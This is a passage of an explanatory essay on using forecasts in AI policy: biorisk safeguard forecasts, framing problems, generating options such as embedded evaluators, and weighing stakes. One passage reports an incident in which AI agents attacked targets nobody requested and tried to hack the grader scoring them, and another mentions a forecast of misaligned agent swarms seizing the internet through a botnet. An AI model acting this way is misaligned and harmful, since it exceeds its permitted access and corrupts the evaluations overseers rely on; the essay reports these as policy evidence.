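The bailout essay argues that randomising doesn't fix futarchy. If a coin flip settles 5% of decisions and all bets count, 95% of the distortion remains. If only the bets on randomised decisions count, prices should reflect the decisions' causal effects, but they become cheap to manipulate. Suppose the government awards 1% of its contracts at random and, for the rest, picks the bidder with the higher price 80% of the time. A bad contractor who pushes up its own price wins the contract about 79% of the time and loses its stake only 0.5% of the time, so it could afford to risk about 160 times what the contract is worth. If the organisers multiplied gains and losses by 100, as in the replication design,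 that would fall to about 1.6 times.

Despite these problems, Dynomight wants more conditional markets, but thinks people should treat them like observational statistics, as one piece of evidence to be sceptical about. It seems right for the minister to treat a conditional forecast from her adviser the same way.

### Forecasts about AI safeguards

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. Participants estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. They then estimated how that probability would change if large language models (LLMs) reached certain abilities and if governments and companies adopted certain safeguards.

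The median expert's baseline forecast was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments, and to 1.25% on the assumption that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary of the study, reports that the median fell to 0.4% when experts assumed two safeguards were both in place. Developers would have to keep the weights of frontier models private and protect the models against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules). Major economies would also have to require companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders.

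On these figures, the safeguards would remove 0.85 percentage points of risk, or about 90% of the increase AI had caused. This estimate is much closer to what a minister needs than a forecast of the epidemic alone. Holding AI's abilities fixed also removes one source of confusion, which is that governments might adopt safeguards because AI had become more dangerous. But the forecasts about safeguards are the hardest to score.

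| Forecast | Median expert | Can anyone score it? |
|---|---|---|
| When AI matches top virologists on the test | After 2030 | Yes, and it was wrong |
| Epidemic in 2028 | 0.3% | Yes, once |
| The same, if AI matches top virologists | 1.5% | Yes, once, since AI appears to have met the condition |
| The same, if half of non-experts can make influenza | 1.25% | Only if AI gets that good and the safeguards are missing |
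| The same, with both safeguards | 0.4% | Only if AI gets that good and the safeguards are in force |
| Effect of the safeguards | −0.85 points | Not directly |

Even the forecasts that will be scored will teach us very little. If no such epidemic happens in 2028, a forecast of 0.3% scores about 0.00001 and a forecast of 1.5% scores about 0.0002. The safeguard forecasts may never be scored, because one of the safeguards is not fully in force in the US. Harvard's Belfer Center notes that US rules on screening DNA orders don't bind all private suppliers.

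The forecast about the virology test soon proved wrong. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model matched a group of top virologists. Taken at face value, the experts' answers implied that the risk for 2028 should now be about 1.5%. But when the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 77 superforecasters and experts later that year, the median estimate was still 0.3%, on a slightly broader definition of the outbreak. The two groups differed, so this isn't a clean test. When experts who expected the milestone after 2030 imagined it arriving early, they may have taken that as a sign that all of AI was advancing very fast. In that case, the 1.5% included much more than the effect of the ability itself.

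The later survey also asked respondents to forecast a causal effect that a trial then measured, which is rare. Active Site, a nonprofit, ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the LLMs of summer 2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compared the results with the forecasts. The table gives the share of novices who completed all three core tasks and the median forecast for each group of respondents.

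| | Internet only | Internet and LLMs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 12% | 27% | +15 points |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 points |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 points |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

The superforecasters came very close in predicting how novices would do without LLMs, while the virologists were far off. The two groups were almost equally wrong about the difference LLMs would make. These predicted differences come from subtracting one median from another, which is crude, and the groups were small, with no statistically significant gaps between them. The difference measured in the trial could also easily be due to chance. Still, this is an example of forecasters predicting the starting point accurately and the effect much less accurately.

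### The branch nobody sees

The trial could measure an effect because it had two groups, but the minister has only one country. If she adopts the testing rule, she will never see the same year without it, so no one can check the adviser's forecast of what would have happened in that case.

She could compare countries instead, but this is close to hopeless for rare disasters. By the usual standards of a statistical test, reliably detecting a fall in risk from 10% to 5% would take about 430 country-years with the rule and 430 without it. Detecting a fall from 60% to 58% would take about 9,500 of each. Researchers would have to count something more common, such as serious flaws found after a model's release, and assume that fewer flaws mean fewer disasters.

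Staggered adoption helps with this. Suppose one country adopts the rule this year, and the number of serious flaws in its developers' models falls from 20 to 12. In a second country, which will adopt the rule next year, the number falls 10%, from 30 to 27. If the first country's number would also have fallen 10% without the rule, it would have ended up at 18, so the rule prevented six flaws. A similar drop in the second country when it adopts the rule would make it less likely that the first country's drop was a coincidence.

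The comparison fails if the first country adopted the rule because flaws were already increasing there. It also fails if the rule affects both countries. A developer that fixes a model to pass the first country's test will probably sell the fixed model in the second, so the comparison would understate the rule's benefit.

The minister can't randomise whether her country has the law, but she could randomise parts of it. If there aren't enough testers for every model in the first year, she could choose by lottery which of the less risky models to test. She could then ask the adviser to predict the difference between tested and untested models before anyone knows the result. After a few dozen such predictions, the adviser would have a record of forecasting policy effects, though mostly small and frequent ones.

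## Framing the problem and generating options

Even a long record of forecasting policy effects covers only the policies somebody has proposed and the harms somebody has asked about. Before a minister asks her adviser for a forecast, she or her officials have already decided what the problem is and which actions to compare. If they got either wrong, accurate forecasts won't necessarily correct the mistake.

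A frame is a statement of the decision, who makes it, over what period, and what they are leaving out. *Framing AI strategy* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) defines a frame more loosely, as an orientation that makes some aspects of an issue stand out and suggests what to ignore. The stricter definition has the advantage that the minister can write the frame down and argue with it.

The official has written down that she is deciding whether to require an outside test before a developer releases a frontier model, and that she will judge the rule by the chance of a serious incident within a year. This frame leaves out what happens inside a laboratory before release, what a rival state is doing, and whether her ministry has anyone who could run the tests. Every useful frame leaves things out, but the omissions matter because her adviser will forecast only what the frame includes.

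### Three readings of the minister's case

The minister frames AI models as products that have to be safe before they go on sale. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has framed them the same way. The Decoder reports that he called for mandatory outside testing for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, with a government agency able to block or withdraw dangerous models. He compared models to aircraft, which have to pass technical inspections.

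Other people see a race between states. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the blogger Alberto describes the responses to Amodei's later proposal to slow AI development. President Trump rejected the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to preserve American dominance, but neither discussed whether the safeguards would work.

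The minister could also see a problem of state capacity, meaning what her government is able to do. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). A government could agree to this without having decided whether to slow AI development.

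| Frame | What the minister is deciding | Period | What she leaves out | Forecasts she needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product safety | Which models may go on sale | Each release | Danger before release, rival states | How often tests catch a dangerous model, how long they take |
| Race with a rival state | How much delay the country can afford | Until the rival catches up | Dangers that both states share | How far behind the rival is, whether it would slow down too |
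| State capacity | What the government should be able to do | Several years | This year's releases | How many testers she can hire, how soon they could examine a model |

Suppose the adviser makes one forecast for each frame, and all three are exactly right. Testing every model would cut the risk of an incident from 10% to 5%. The tests would delay the country's developers by three months, when they are only two months ahead of their rivals. The ministry can hire enough people to test 6 of the 20 models due next year. The product-safety forecast is a reason to adopt the rule, the race forecast is a reason not to, and the capacity forecast is a reason to start by hiring.

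The minister should probably look at the case in all three ways. But she then has to decide how much each one matters, and she can't work that out from the adviser's accuracy on all three.

### Solving the wrong problem precisely

Statisticians call a false alarm an error of the first kind and a missed danger an error of the second kind. Mitroff and Featheringham (1974), in *On systemic problem solving and the error of the third kind*, added another, the probability of solving a different problem from the one that needed solving. HR Exchange Network's *Don't Solve the Wrong Problems Precisely!* calls this "solving the wrong problem precisely".

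*Surprising but true* (Nutt, 1999), a study of how managers make decisions, gives the example of a growing backlog of social security appeals at the Ohio Department of Claims. The department's director treated this as a problem of slow handling, and his staff began grouping similar claims to process them in bulk. The backlog kept growing until claims took a year. The director then stumbled on a loophole that had accidentally made it easier to qualify for benefits. He told the legislature, which closed it.

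A forecaster could have predicted the size of that backlog every month and earned an excellent Brier score while the department worked on the wrong problem. The score averages errors only over the questions somebody asked, so if nobody asked whether the law had a loophole, missing it doesn't affect the score.

Giving important questions more weight would help if organisers knew which questions were important, but an organiser who wrongly thinks the problem is slow handling will give the most weight to questions about handling.

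The minister could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose the adviser's 10% risk estimate is correct, but only 4 percentage points come from models after release. The other 6 come from what models do inside laboratories while developers are training and evaluating them. A pre-release test that halves the risk after release would cut the total only to 8%. Even years of improving the test could not bring it below 6%.

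There is some reason to worry about those 6 points. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) discusses an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to hack into the grader evaluating their performance. A rule about releases doesn't cover what happens during a developer's own evaluations.

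Professional training is one source of these errors. According to *Problem Defining and the Consulting Process*, consultants from different disciplines tend to see the same situation as different problems. An industrial engineer, for instance, might blame the flow of materials. Similarly, an adviser trained in forecasting may see the testing rule mainly as a question about probabilities. *Management of Type III Error in Problem Identification* adds that the error often lies beneath sophisticated tools. A forecast with a long scoring history is a fairly sophisticated tool, so the error may lie beneath it too.

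The remedy is less clear. *Dialectical Decision Theory* recommends setting opposing views against each other. But Baer, Dirks and Nickerson point out that the best-known such techniques, including devil's advocacy, mostly examine proposed solutions and the assumptions behind them. They argue that nearly all theories of strategic decision making take the statement of the problem as given. So if the minister appoints someone to attack the testing rule, she may get a long debate about testing. She would do better to ask that person to argue that testing is the wrong subject.

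The idea of a third kind of error also has a weakness, because applying it requires knowing what the right problem was. In Ohio, this was obvious once the director found the loophole. In AI policy, people who worry about accidents and people who worry about China can each accuse the other of solving the wrong problem, and they may never find evidence that settles the dispute.

### How few options people consider

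Once the minister has framed the problem, she needs options. So far she has two, adopting the rule and doing nothing. Nutt's research suggests that most managers develop fewer.

Nutt studied 356 decisions by managers in medium and large organisations in the US and Canada, about a quarter of them public agencies. For each decision he interviewed the person responsible and one other person who knew it well, and he kept only cases where their accounts agreed. He then checked whether the organisation was still using the decision two years after putting it into effect.

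The managers developed more than one option in fewer than 20% of cases. When they did, 70% of the decisions succeeded, compared with 56% of the rest. (Retellings vary. IMD's *Rethinking out of the box* reports from Nutt's studies that managers considered a single alternative in seven out of ten cases, and that over half of those decisions failed, compared with under a third of the others.)

One of Nutt's cases shows how a single option can trap people. During an energy crisis, an air-conditioning manufacturer took up another company's design for a solar heat pump, which needed a part called a heat wheel. The manufacturer spent eight years looking for a suitable material for the wheel and never found one. A good forecaster might have saved it several years by putting a low probability on success, but it would still have needed someone to ask what else it could sell.

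The 14-point gap is weaker evidence than it looks because Nutt observed these decisions rather than assigning some managers to consider more options. Suppose the number of options has no effect, and unhurried decisions succeed 80% of the time and rushed ones 50%. If two-thirds of the decisions with several options were unhurried, but only a fifth of the others were, the success rates would still be 70% and 56%, the same 14-point gap. The smaller group also has only about 70 decisions, so a rough calculation puts the true gap anywhere between 2 and 26 points.

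Nutt's definition of success also makes his results harder to apply to laws. He counted a decision as successful if people kept using it, so a merger succeeded if the companies completed it. By that standard, a useless testing rule that stays in force is a success. Nutt does report that decisions in wider use also tended to rate higher on value, but people inside the organisation gave those ratings.

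So his studies are good evidence that managers rarely develop several options, but only suggestive evidence that developing more would help them. It is still plausible that more options would help, since an extra one takes little effort to consider and the minister can always reject it.

### Objectives people leave out

Nutt also found that 70% of decisions lasted when managers began by setting an objective, compared with 56% when they began with a ready-made idea. An objective such as "fewer serious incidents" leaves room for many measures besides a ready-made idea such as "require a test". This finding is also observational, and the approach depends on people being able to say what their objectives are.

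Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, tested that assumption. They asked MBA students to imagine choosing a business school, a choice all of them had recently made, and to list every objective that mattered to them. The students then saw a master list of 28 possible objectives and ticked the relevant ones. The 62 who completed the task properly ticked an average of 13.6, but had thought of only 6.0 of those themselves. Seventy-one percent of the students had missed at least one objective they later ranked in their top five.

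In the next study, executive MBA students ranked their objectives a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had come up with themselves. Of these students, 35% had missed the objective they ranked first. In a third study, students had a week to think about a real choice they were facing, a summer internship, and still missed more than half of the objectives they later ticked. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated the missed objectives 6.8 on average and the ones they had thought of 7.4.

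People may tick anything on a list that sounds sensible, which would exaggerate how much they had forgotten. The internship study partly addresses this concern. The researchers included a bogus objective, mentoring other employees, in the final ratings, and it scored only 2.9, so the students weren't rating everything highly. But Bond and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that forgetting objectives leads to worse decisions.

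Their other evidence comes from Seagate Software, a new business that a disc-drive manufacturer had built by buying about a dozen firms. Keeney interviewed 12 executives about the company's objectives for about an hour each, and they could add to their lists afterwards. Together they named 39 specific objectives, but on average each named only 14, or 36%. The group agreed that the combined list represented the company's objectives.

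If the minister lists safety and speed as objectives but forgets that she wants small developers to survive, she won't request a forecast of what the test would cost a company with ten employees. She might also miss an option, such as a public laboratory that tests small companies' models for free.

### Asking more people, or asking a machine

The Seagate result suggests that asking advisers separately and combining their lists would be an easy remedy. Suppose each adviser has a 36% chance of thinking of a particular good option. (This figure comes from the Seagate result, which was about objectives, and is used here only for illustration.) If five advisers think independently, the chance that at least one of them finds the option is 1 − 0.64⁵, or about 89%. If they meet first and settle on the same way of seeing the problem, the chance may be barely higher than 36%.

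Checklists can also help. Stein-Perlman lists the kinds of action open to states, including regulating, funding research, acquiring capabilities, sharing information, negotiating and setting standards. The minister's testing rule is an example of regulating. Going through the rest might lead her to fund research on better tests or negotiate a shared standard with a neighbouring country. But as Stein-Perlman notes, a really new action can't already be part of what an actor does, so a list of familiar actions is more useful for recalling options than for inventing them.

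An AI adviser can list many options without solving the problem, because the list may have very little variety. A language model can write fifty options in the time an official takes to write three, and Csaszar, who defends the idea of AI strategists, expects machines to search far more combinations than people can. But if the minister asks for ways to design a test before release, the fifty suggestions may all be tests before release, and the longer list won't correct the error of the third kind.

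If five officials each consult the same model and it tends to give similar answers, the minister has something closer to one independent adviser than five. Five governments that rely on the same model might likewise all overlook the same option and take their agreement as reassurance. To guard against this, officials could list their own options before consulting the model, and the minister could count its suggestions as separate options only if they would change different things.

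### What happened to "pause or not"

For a long time, the debate about slowing AI also considered few options. In 2023, an open letter called for a pause on giant AI experiments, and people argued for or against it. Amodei says a pause made little sense at the time, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. In his view, nobody had a good answer for how to use the extra time.

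His September 2026 essay changes the question from whether to stop to how fast to go. He describes "pacing" as giving companies enough time to make their models safe and letting outsiders confirm that they have done so, without halting training or technical progress. He proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks, and commits Anthropic to this step whatever other companies do.
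2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support for legal reasons.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side is complying.

Amodei's sequel two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlined principles for legislation. These include testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Amodei also reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

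These options weren't entirely new. Stein-Perlman's 2023 list of things laboratories could do included making themselves transparent to an external auditor and coordinating with other laboratories to avoid risky systems. *Coordinated Pausing* describes a scheme in which developers pause when a model fails certain evaluations and resume only when they meet safety thresholds. Its four versions range from a voluntary one that relies on public pressure to one in which the law requires developers to test their models and pause if they find dangerous capabilities. Amodei added a more specific arrangement and a company willing to try it.

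Each option gives forecasters something new to predict.

| Option | A question that forecasters could score |
|---|---|
| A general halt | Will any government order one by the end of 2027? |
| A pause after a failed evaluation | Will a developer whose model fails stop work within a month? |
| Embedded evaluators | Will they report an incident that the company had kept quiet? |
| Common limits on progress | Will two rival companies adopt the same limit? |

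Before anyone suggested embedded evaluators, a forecaster could have answered questions about a halt or a pause, but there would have been no questions about evaluators. Suppose that in June 2026 a forecaster gave a 2% chance that any government would order a general halt by the end of the year. If none does, the forecaster scores 0.0004, which is almost perfect. The score is the same whether companies let in outside evaluators or change nothing, because both count as "no halt".

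The forecaster could have asked whether a leading company would give outsiders employee-like access by 2027 only after thinking of that option. Someone with an average Brier score who had read Stein-Perlman's list was in a better position to write that question than an excellent forecaster who hadn't read it.

Amodei's essay contains both forecasts and options, which can succeed or fail separately. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of misaligned agents could be capable of taking over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Embedded evaluators might be worth having even if this forecast is far too pessimistic, and they might not be enough if it is right.

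The people who suggest options have their own interests and ways of framing the problem. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Anthropic was preparing for a public share offering when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a plan under which companies would keep building AI. In a follow-up essay, Amodei says that stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, and that the question has always been how to build AI as well as whether to. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi replies that Amodei has to take this position because his company's strategy makes sense only if careful work can make the risks acceptable. Thezvi also complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

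It seems fair to warn that widening a list of options can also remove one. Amodei gave governments more options between stopping and carrying on, but he also argued that they should rule out stopping, so a minister who accepted his whole framing would no longer consider it.

For her decision, the embedded evaluators are the most useful addition. If evaluators inside the laboratories removed a third of the 10% risk, both from the 4 points that arise after release and the 6 that arise before it, the risk would fall to about 6.7%, compared with 8% under the testing rule. These numbers are invented and the comparison might easily go the other way, but she couldn't have made it when her only options were the testing rule and doing nothing.

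### Forecasters frame questions too

A defender of forecasters could object that this account makes them sound too passive. Good forecasters break a question into parts as well as estimating the answer, and choosing the parts involves deciding what matters, which is a form of framing. This objection doesn't depend on the stronger claim that choosing a question is itself forecasting.

The Ohio backlog is a good test because breaking down the question would probably have helped. Next year's backlog is this year's backlog, plus new claims, minus the claims that staff settle. With invented figures, that is 10,000 + 12,000 − 11,000 = 11,000. A forecaster who worked this out would have looked up the number of new claims, noticed that it was rising and perhaps asked why, which would have led them to the loophole.

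But suppose the backlog had been growing by 1,000 a year. A forecaster who extended the trend would also have predicted 11,000 and received the same Brier score without learning anything about the cause, because the score measures only the accuracy of the final number.

The same is true of the adviser's 10%. If an adviser splits it into 4 points after release and 6 before, the minister learns that her rule may be aimed at the smaller danger. A split of 9 and 1 would mean that the rule is aimed at nearly all of it. Both forecasts get the same score because both total 10%, so the minister should ask to see the parts. She can have them scored separately if they describe events that people can check. After enough of those questions, she would have some evidence about whether the adviser divides up problems in a way that matches the world.

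This gives forecasters an advantage in finding mistakes within a frame, but it helps less with what the frame leaves out. However carefully the adviser divides up the chance of an incident within a year, the parts will all be incidents within that year, and won't include a shortage of testers in three years' time or a rival state's reaction to the law.

Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson, who write about research on existential risks (threats to humanity's long-term survival), think this earlier work matters most when a field is young. The field's problems are still tangled and vague, and somebody has to identify the central questions and clarify the concepts before other research can be of much use. They were arguing for more funding for research like their own, so they aren't neutral. Still, AI governance fits their description better than most of the subjects on which forecasters earned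 their reputations. Forecasters who are asked whether a particular prime minister will leave office by January, for example, don't have to work out what the question should be.

Business leaders may have a similar pattern of strengths. *Stop Jumping to Solutions!*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that most of the senior executives its writers have worked with decide very well when the objectives are clear and the options are specific and predefined. This is only the writers' impression. But a tournament also gives forecasters clear objectives and specific, predefined options, and the minister's adviser may never have had to work without them.

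## Weighing values when the forecast is agreed

Suppose the minister has framed her problem well, narrowed her options to adopting the testing rule or doing nothing, and hired two advisers who agree on every forecast. Both put the chance of a serious incident within a year at 10% without the rule and 4% with it. They also agree on what the rule would cost and what an incident would do, such as shut several hospitals for a week. One adviser still recommends the rule and the other recommends against it, and neither has made a mistake.

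They disagree about the stakes, which are how good or bad each outcome is for those whose interests the decision should serve. Let *H* be the harm of an incident and *C* the cost of the rule, measured on the same scale. The rule is worth adopting if

(0.10 − 0.04) × *H* > *C*, which means *H*/*C* > 1/0.06 ≈ 16.7.

So the rule is worth adopting only if an incident would do more than about 17 times as much harm as the rule costs. Suppose the rule costs $10 million. An adviser who thinks an incident would do 10 times that much harm expects the rule to prevent $6 million of harm on average, and rejects it. An adviser who thinks it would do 30 times as much expects the rule to prevent $18 million, and accepts it. Because they agree on the probabilities, their Brier scores will be identical whatever happens.

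The same calculation gives an action threshold, the probability above which acting is better than not acting. If the rule removes 60% of the risk, however large the risk is, the threshold is *C*/(0.6*H*).

| How many times worse an incident is than the rule | Adopt the rule if the risk without it is above |
|---|---|
| 5 | 33% |
| 10 | 17% |
| 30 | 5.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.17% |

The table also shows when a better forecast would help. Someone who says 30 would adopt the rule at a risk of either 6% or 60%, so there is little point in paying the adviser to find out whether the 10% estimate should be 12%.

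When the stakes are very high, the direction of a policy's effect matters far more than the size of the risk. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on how governments should prepare for transformative AI, starts from the possibility of a change at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution within years or decades. It concludes that "virtually anything they can do to even marginally improve the odds" will be worth its cost. That is right for a measure that does improve the odds, but at such stakes a measure that slightly worsens them is a disaster.

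The ratio of 10 or 30 depends partly on how much damage an incident would do, so it isn't purely a matter of values. If one adviser expects the hospitals to close for a day and the other for a month, they have a factual disagreement that they can investigate. The minister should ask them to estimate the damage in hospital days or deaths before she asks how bad that damage would be.

### Working out the stakes

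The two advisers already knew their ratios, but the minister may not know whether hers is 10 or 30. Standard decision theory assumes that she does. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) drops this assumption and treats finding out as work, which it calls judgment, though this is only one part of strategic judgment. A bank that is unsure whether a card payment is fraudulent needs to know the probability of fraud and how much it loses by refusing an honest customer or approving a thief. Working out those losses takes time and effort.

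The model has a safe action, whose payoff is fixed, and a risky action, whose payoff depends on the situation. For the minister, the safe action is leaving the law alone, and the risky one is adopting the rule. In this example, with invented numbers, leaving the law alone is worth 6. Next year is equally likely to be dangerous or calm. In each kind of year, the rule is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0, and she doesn't yet know which.

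- If she has no forecast and hasn't thought about the payoffs, the rule is worth 5 on average, so she leaves the law alone and gets 6.
- If she has a perfect forecast of which kind of year is coming but hasn't thought about the payoffs, the rule is still worth 5 on average, so she still gets 6.
- If she has worked out both payoffs but has no forecast, she adopts the rule only when it is worth 10 in both kinds of year. That happens a quarter of the time, so she averages 7.
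- If she has the forecast and has worked out the payoffs, she averages 8.

A perfect forecast is therefore worth nothing to her until she has thought about the stakes. After that, it is worth 1.

Thinking also delays the decision, and a late decision is worth less. In the next table, working out the payoff for one kind of year reduces the value of whatever she eventually does.

| Value left after working out one kind of year | Best average without a forecast | Best average with a perfect forecast | What the forecast adds |
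|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6.00 | 6.00 | 0 |
| 80% | 6.00 | 6.40 | 0.40 |
| 94% | 6.35 | 7.52 | 1.17 |
| 100% | 7.00 | 8.00 | 1.00 |

When thinking is slow, with a forecast she can limit her effort to one kind of year. Prediction and judgment are then complements, meaning that an improvement in either makes the other more valuable. When thinking is very quick, she can work through both kinds of year without a forecast, so the forecast saves her less. Prediction and judgment then become substitutes, and better prediction lowers the value of further improvements in judgment. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the switch from complements to substitutes happens at a particular quality of judgment, just below 94% in this example.

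Their model also covers decisions with many possible situations. If a machine learns to recognise more of them, it becomes worthwhile for people to work out what to do in each. But once somebody has worked out the best response to a common situation, a programmer can write it into the machine, and people no longer have to decide. For example, the ministry might automate its response when a model fails a standard test and leave unusual failures to officials.

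The model assumes that a decider who thinks for long enough will discover the right payoff, which is not always true. The minister's two advisers could think for a year and still say 10 and 30. Agrawal and colleagues also assume that only humans can do this work, because an AI had no way of inferring what people want. That assumption was safer in 2019 than it is now. Finally, they acknowledge that they model a single decider, whereas the minister is deciding for millions of people who want different things.

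### Giving an adviser the stakes

Once the minister settles on a ratio, she can give it to an adviser and ask for a recommendation. The adviser has to apply the ratio correctly without letting it change the probability. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested whether small language models could do this.

The researchers wrote 200 cases using 20 public datasets on subjects such as medicine, finance and education. In one case, a 27-year-old student has no scholarship and has passed none of nine courses. They asked each model five times for the probability that the student would drop out, without mentioning any decision, and averaged the answers. Then, in a fresh conversation, they gave the model the same facts, told it how serious each of the two possible mistakes would be, and asked it for the probability again and for a decision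 on whether to offer the student academic support.

Let *p* be the probability of dropping out, *c*_FP the cost of a false positive (supporting a student who would have stayed) and *c*_FN the cost of a false negative (failing to support one who leaves). Offering support has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c*_FP, and holding back has an expected cost of *p* × *c*_FN. The two are equal when

*p** = *c*_FP / (*c*_FP + *c*_FN).

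If unnecessary support counts as a loss of 100 and a missed dropout as a loss of 1,000, support is worth offering when the probability of dropout is above 100/1,100, or about 9%. If the losses are reversed, the threshold is about 91%. A model that estimates a 60% probability of dropout should offer support in the first case but not in the second, and should report 60% in both.

(This formula needs adjusting for the testing rule, because it assumes that acting prevents the whole loss. If an incident is 30 times as bad as the rule, a rule that prevented every incident would have a threshold of 1/30, or 3.3%. The threshold of 5.6% is higher because her rule leaves two-fifths of the risk.)

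Yamin and colleagues used five pairs of costs and described each pair in eight ways, for example as an insurance purchase, a bet or a choice between a certain payment and an uncertain one, though the description should have made no difference. They tested six models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families, the largest with 12 billion parameters, and most did badly. When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same answer, and the larger models were hardly better. Mentioning the costs also shifted the probabilities the models gave by roughly 16 to 24 percentage points more than random variation would explain.

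Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the contradictions to between 5% and 8% for three of the larger models, but the others still made errors in at least 15% of cases. The researchers then trained the models on worked examples that paired each model's original probability with the action that followed from it. After this, the same three models misapplied the costs in fewer than 2% of cases when the costs were in a familiar format. But when the format was completely new, three of the six models did worse than they had with step-by-step reasoning before training, apparently because they had learned the familiar formats better than the principle.

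In another test, the researchers replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence of the same length, such as how many minutes the support would take to arrange. The right response was to give the probability, say which cost was missing and decline to decide. When answering directly, the untrained models correctly identified what was missing, or that nothing was, 11% to 43% of the time. Training raised this to 85% for the smallest Gemma model and at least 93% for the other five models. But models trained both to check for missing costs and to make the decision became worse at deciding when they had all the costs. Using a separate model for each task was the most accurate arrangement for five of the six.

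Yamin and colleagues chose small models because many organisations can't send their data to an outside company or afford a frontier model for every decision. They didn't test frontier models, but they cite earlier evaluations and describe these models as imperfect, fairly coherent decision-makers whose actions can still diverge from their stated beliefs. The minister therefore shouldn't assume that a leading model would fail as the small ones did. Passing the test wouldn't show that a model's advice was good either, because the test measures whether its decisions fit its own probabilities, which may be inaccurate, and somebody else supplies the values.

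The minister could run a version of the test on any adviser, human or AI. She would ask for the probability of an incident before mentioning the stakes. A week later, she would tell the adviser that an incident would be a catastrophe for the country and ask again. If the answer has risen from 10% to 20% and there has been no news, the adviser is putting values into the forecast. She could also ask for a recommendation without saying how she weighs delay against safety. A careful adviser would ask how she weighs them, or would give the break-even ratio of 17 and let her decide.

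### Can a forecast be free of values?

In the 1950s, the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid making value judgments. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. A tester should want more evidence before declaring a model safe if a mistake could close hospitals than if it would only embarrass the developer.

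Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and leave each user to combine it with their own stakes. On this view, the minister's advisers can use the same 10% probability whether their ratio is 10 or 30.

Rudner anticipated this reply. He would say that settling on 10% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 10%, so the scientist still has to decide whether the evidence for it is good enough. This seems weaker than his original point, because a forecaster can hold a degree of belief without declaring it proven, and a proper scoring rule rewards reporting that belief whatever the stakes.

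Heather Douglas, a more recent critic, makes an objection that is harder to answer. She points out that scientists also make choices while they collect and classify evidence, and that errors at that stage can harm people too. Suppose the adviser estimates the risk from 20 comparable country-years. Two had a clearly serious incident, and another two had a borderline one, such as an attack that staff stopped just in time. The estimate is 10% without the borderline events and 20% with them. For someone who thinks an incident is 10 times as bad as the rule, the threshold is 17%, so the recommendation depends on whether the adviser counts the borderline events.

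In Douglas's view, values can affect how much evidence to demand but can't serve as evidence themselves. The adviser in this example can go some way towards Jeffrey's ideal by reporting both figures and explaining the difference. The adviser can't do this for every small choice, but can for the few that would change the decision. If the forecasting question defines "serious incident" precisely, the adviser has less room to choose, though whoever wrote the definition made the choice instead.

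Some institutions try to maintain Jeffrey's division of labour. Sherman Kent, a historian who helped establish intelligence analysis as a profession in the United States, wanted analysts to be close enough to policymakers to know what they needed, but not so close that they started arguing for policies. American intelligence analysts still generally avoid recommending policy. The International AI Safety Report, written for governments by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews the evidence on AI's abilities, risks and safeguards without recommending particular policies. Futarchy divides the work similarly, with voters choosing the goals and markets making the forecasts.

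This restraint makes it harder for analysts to present their own view of the right ratio as a finding. It doesn't remove Douglas's problem, because they still choose which dangers to study and what to count as evidence. The disadvantage is that the minister gets a summary of the evidence and has to judge the right ratio herself, perhaps with less understanding of what an incident would be like than the analysts have.

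### Two plans from similar forecasts

In real disputes about AI, people don't usually say which of their disagreements are about values. Two well-known plans for superintelligence (AI much more capable than humans) start from similar forecasts but make very different recommendations.

In the essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) expected superintelligence by 2030. The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecasting accuracy Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls eerie. In the group's scenario *AI 2040*, superintelligence would also have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not delayed it.

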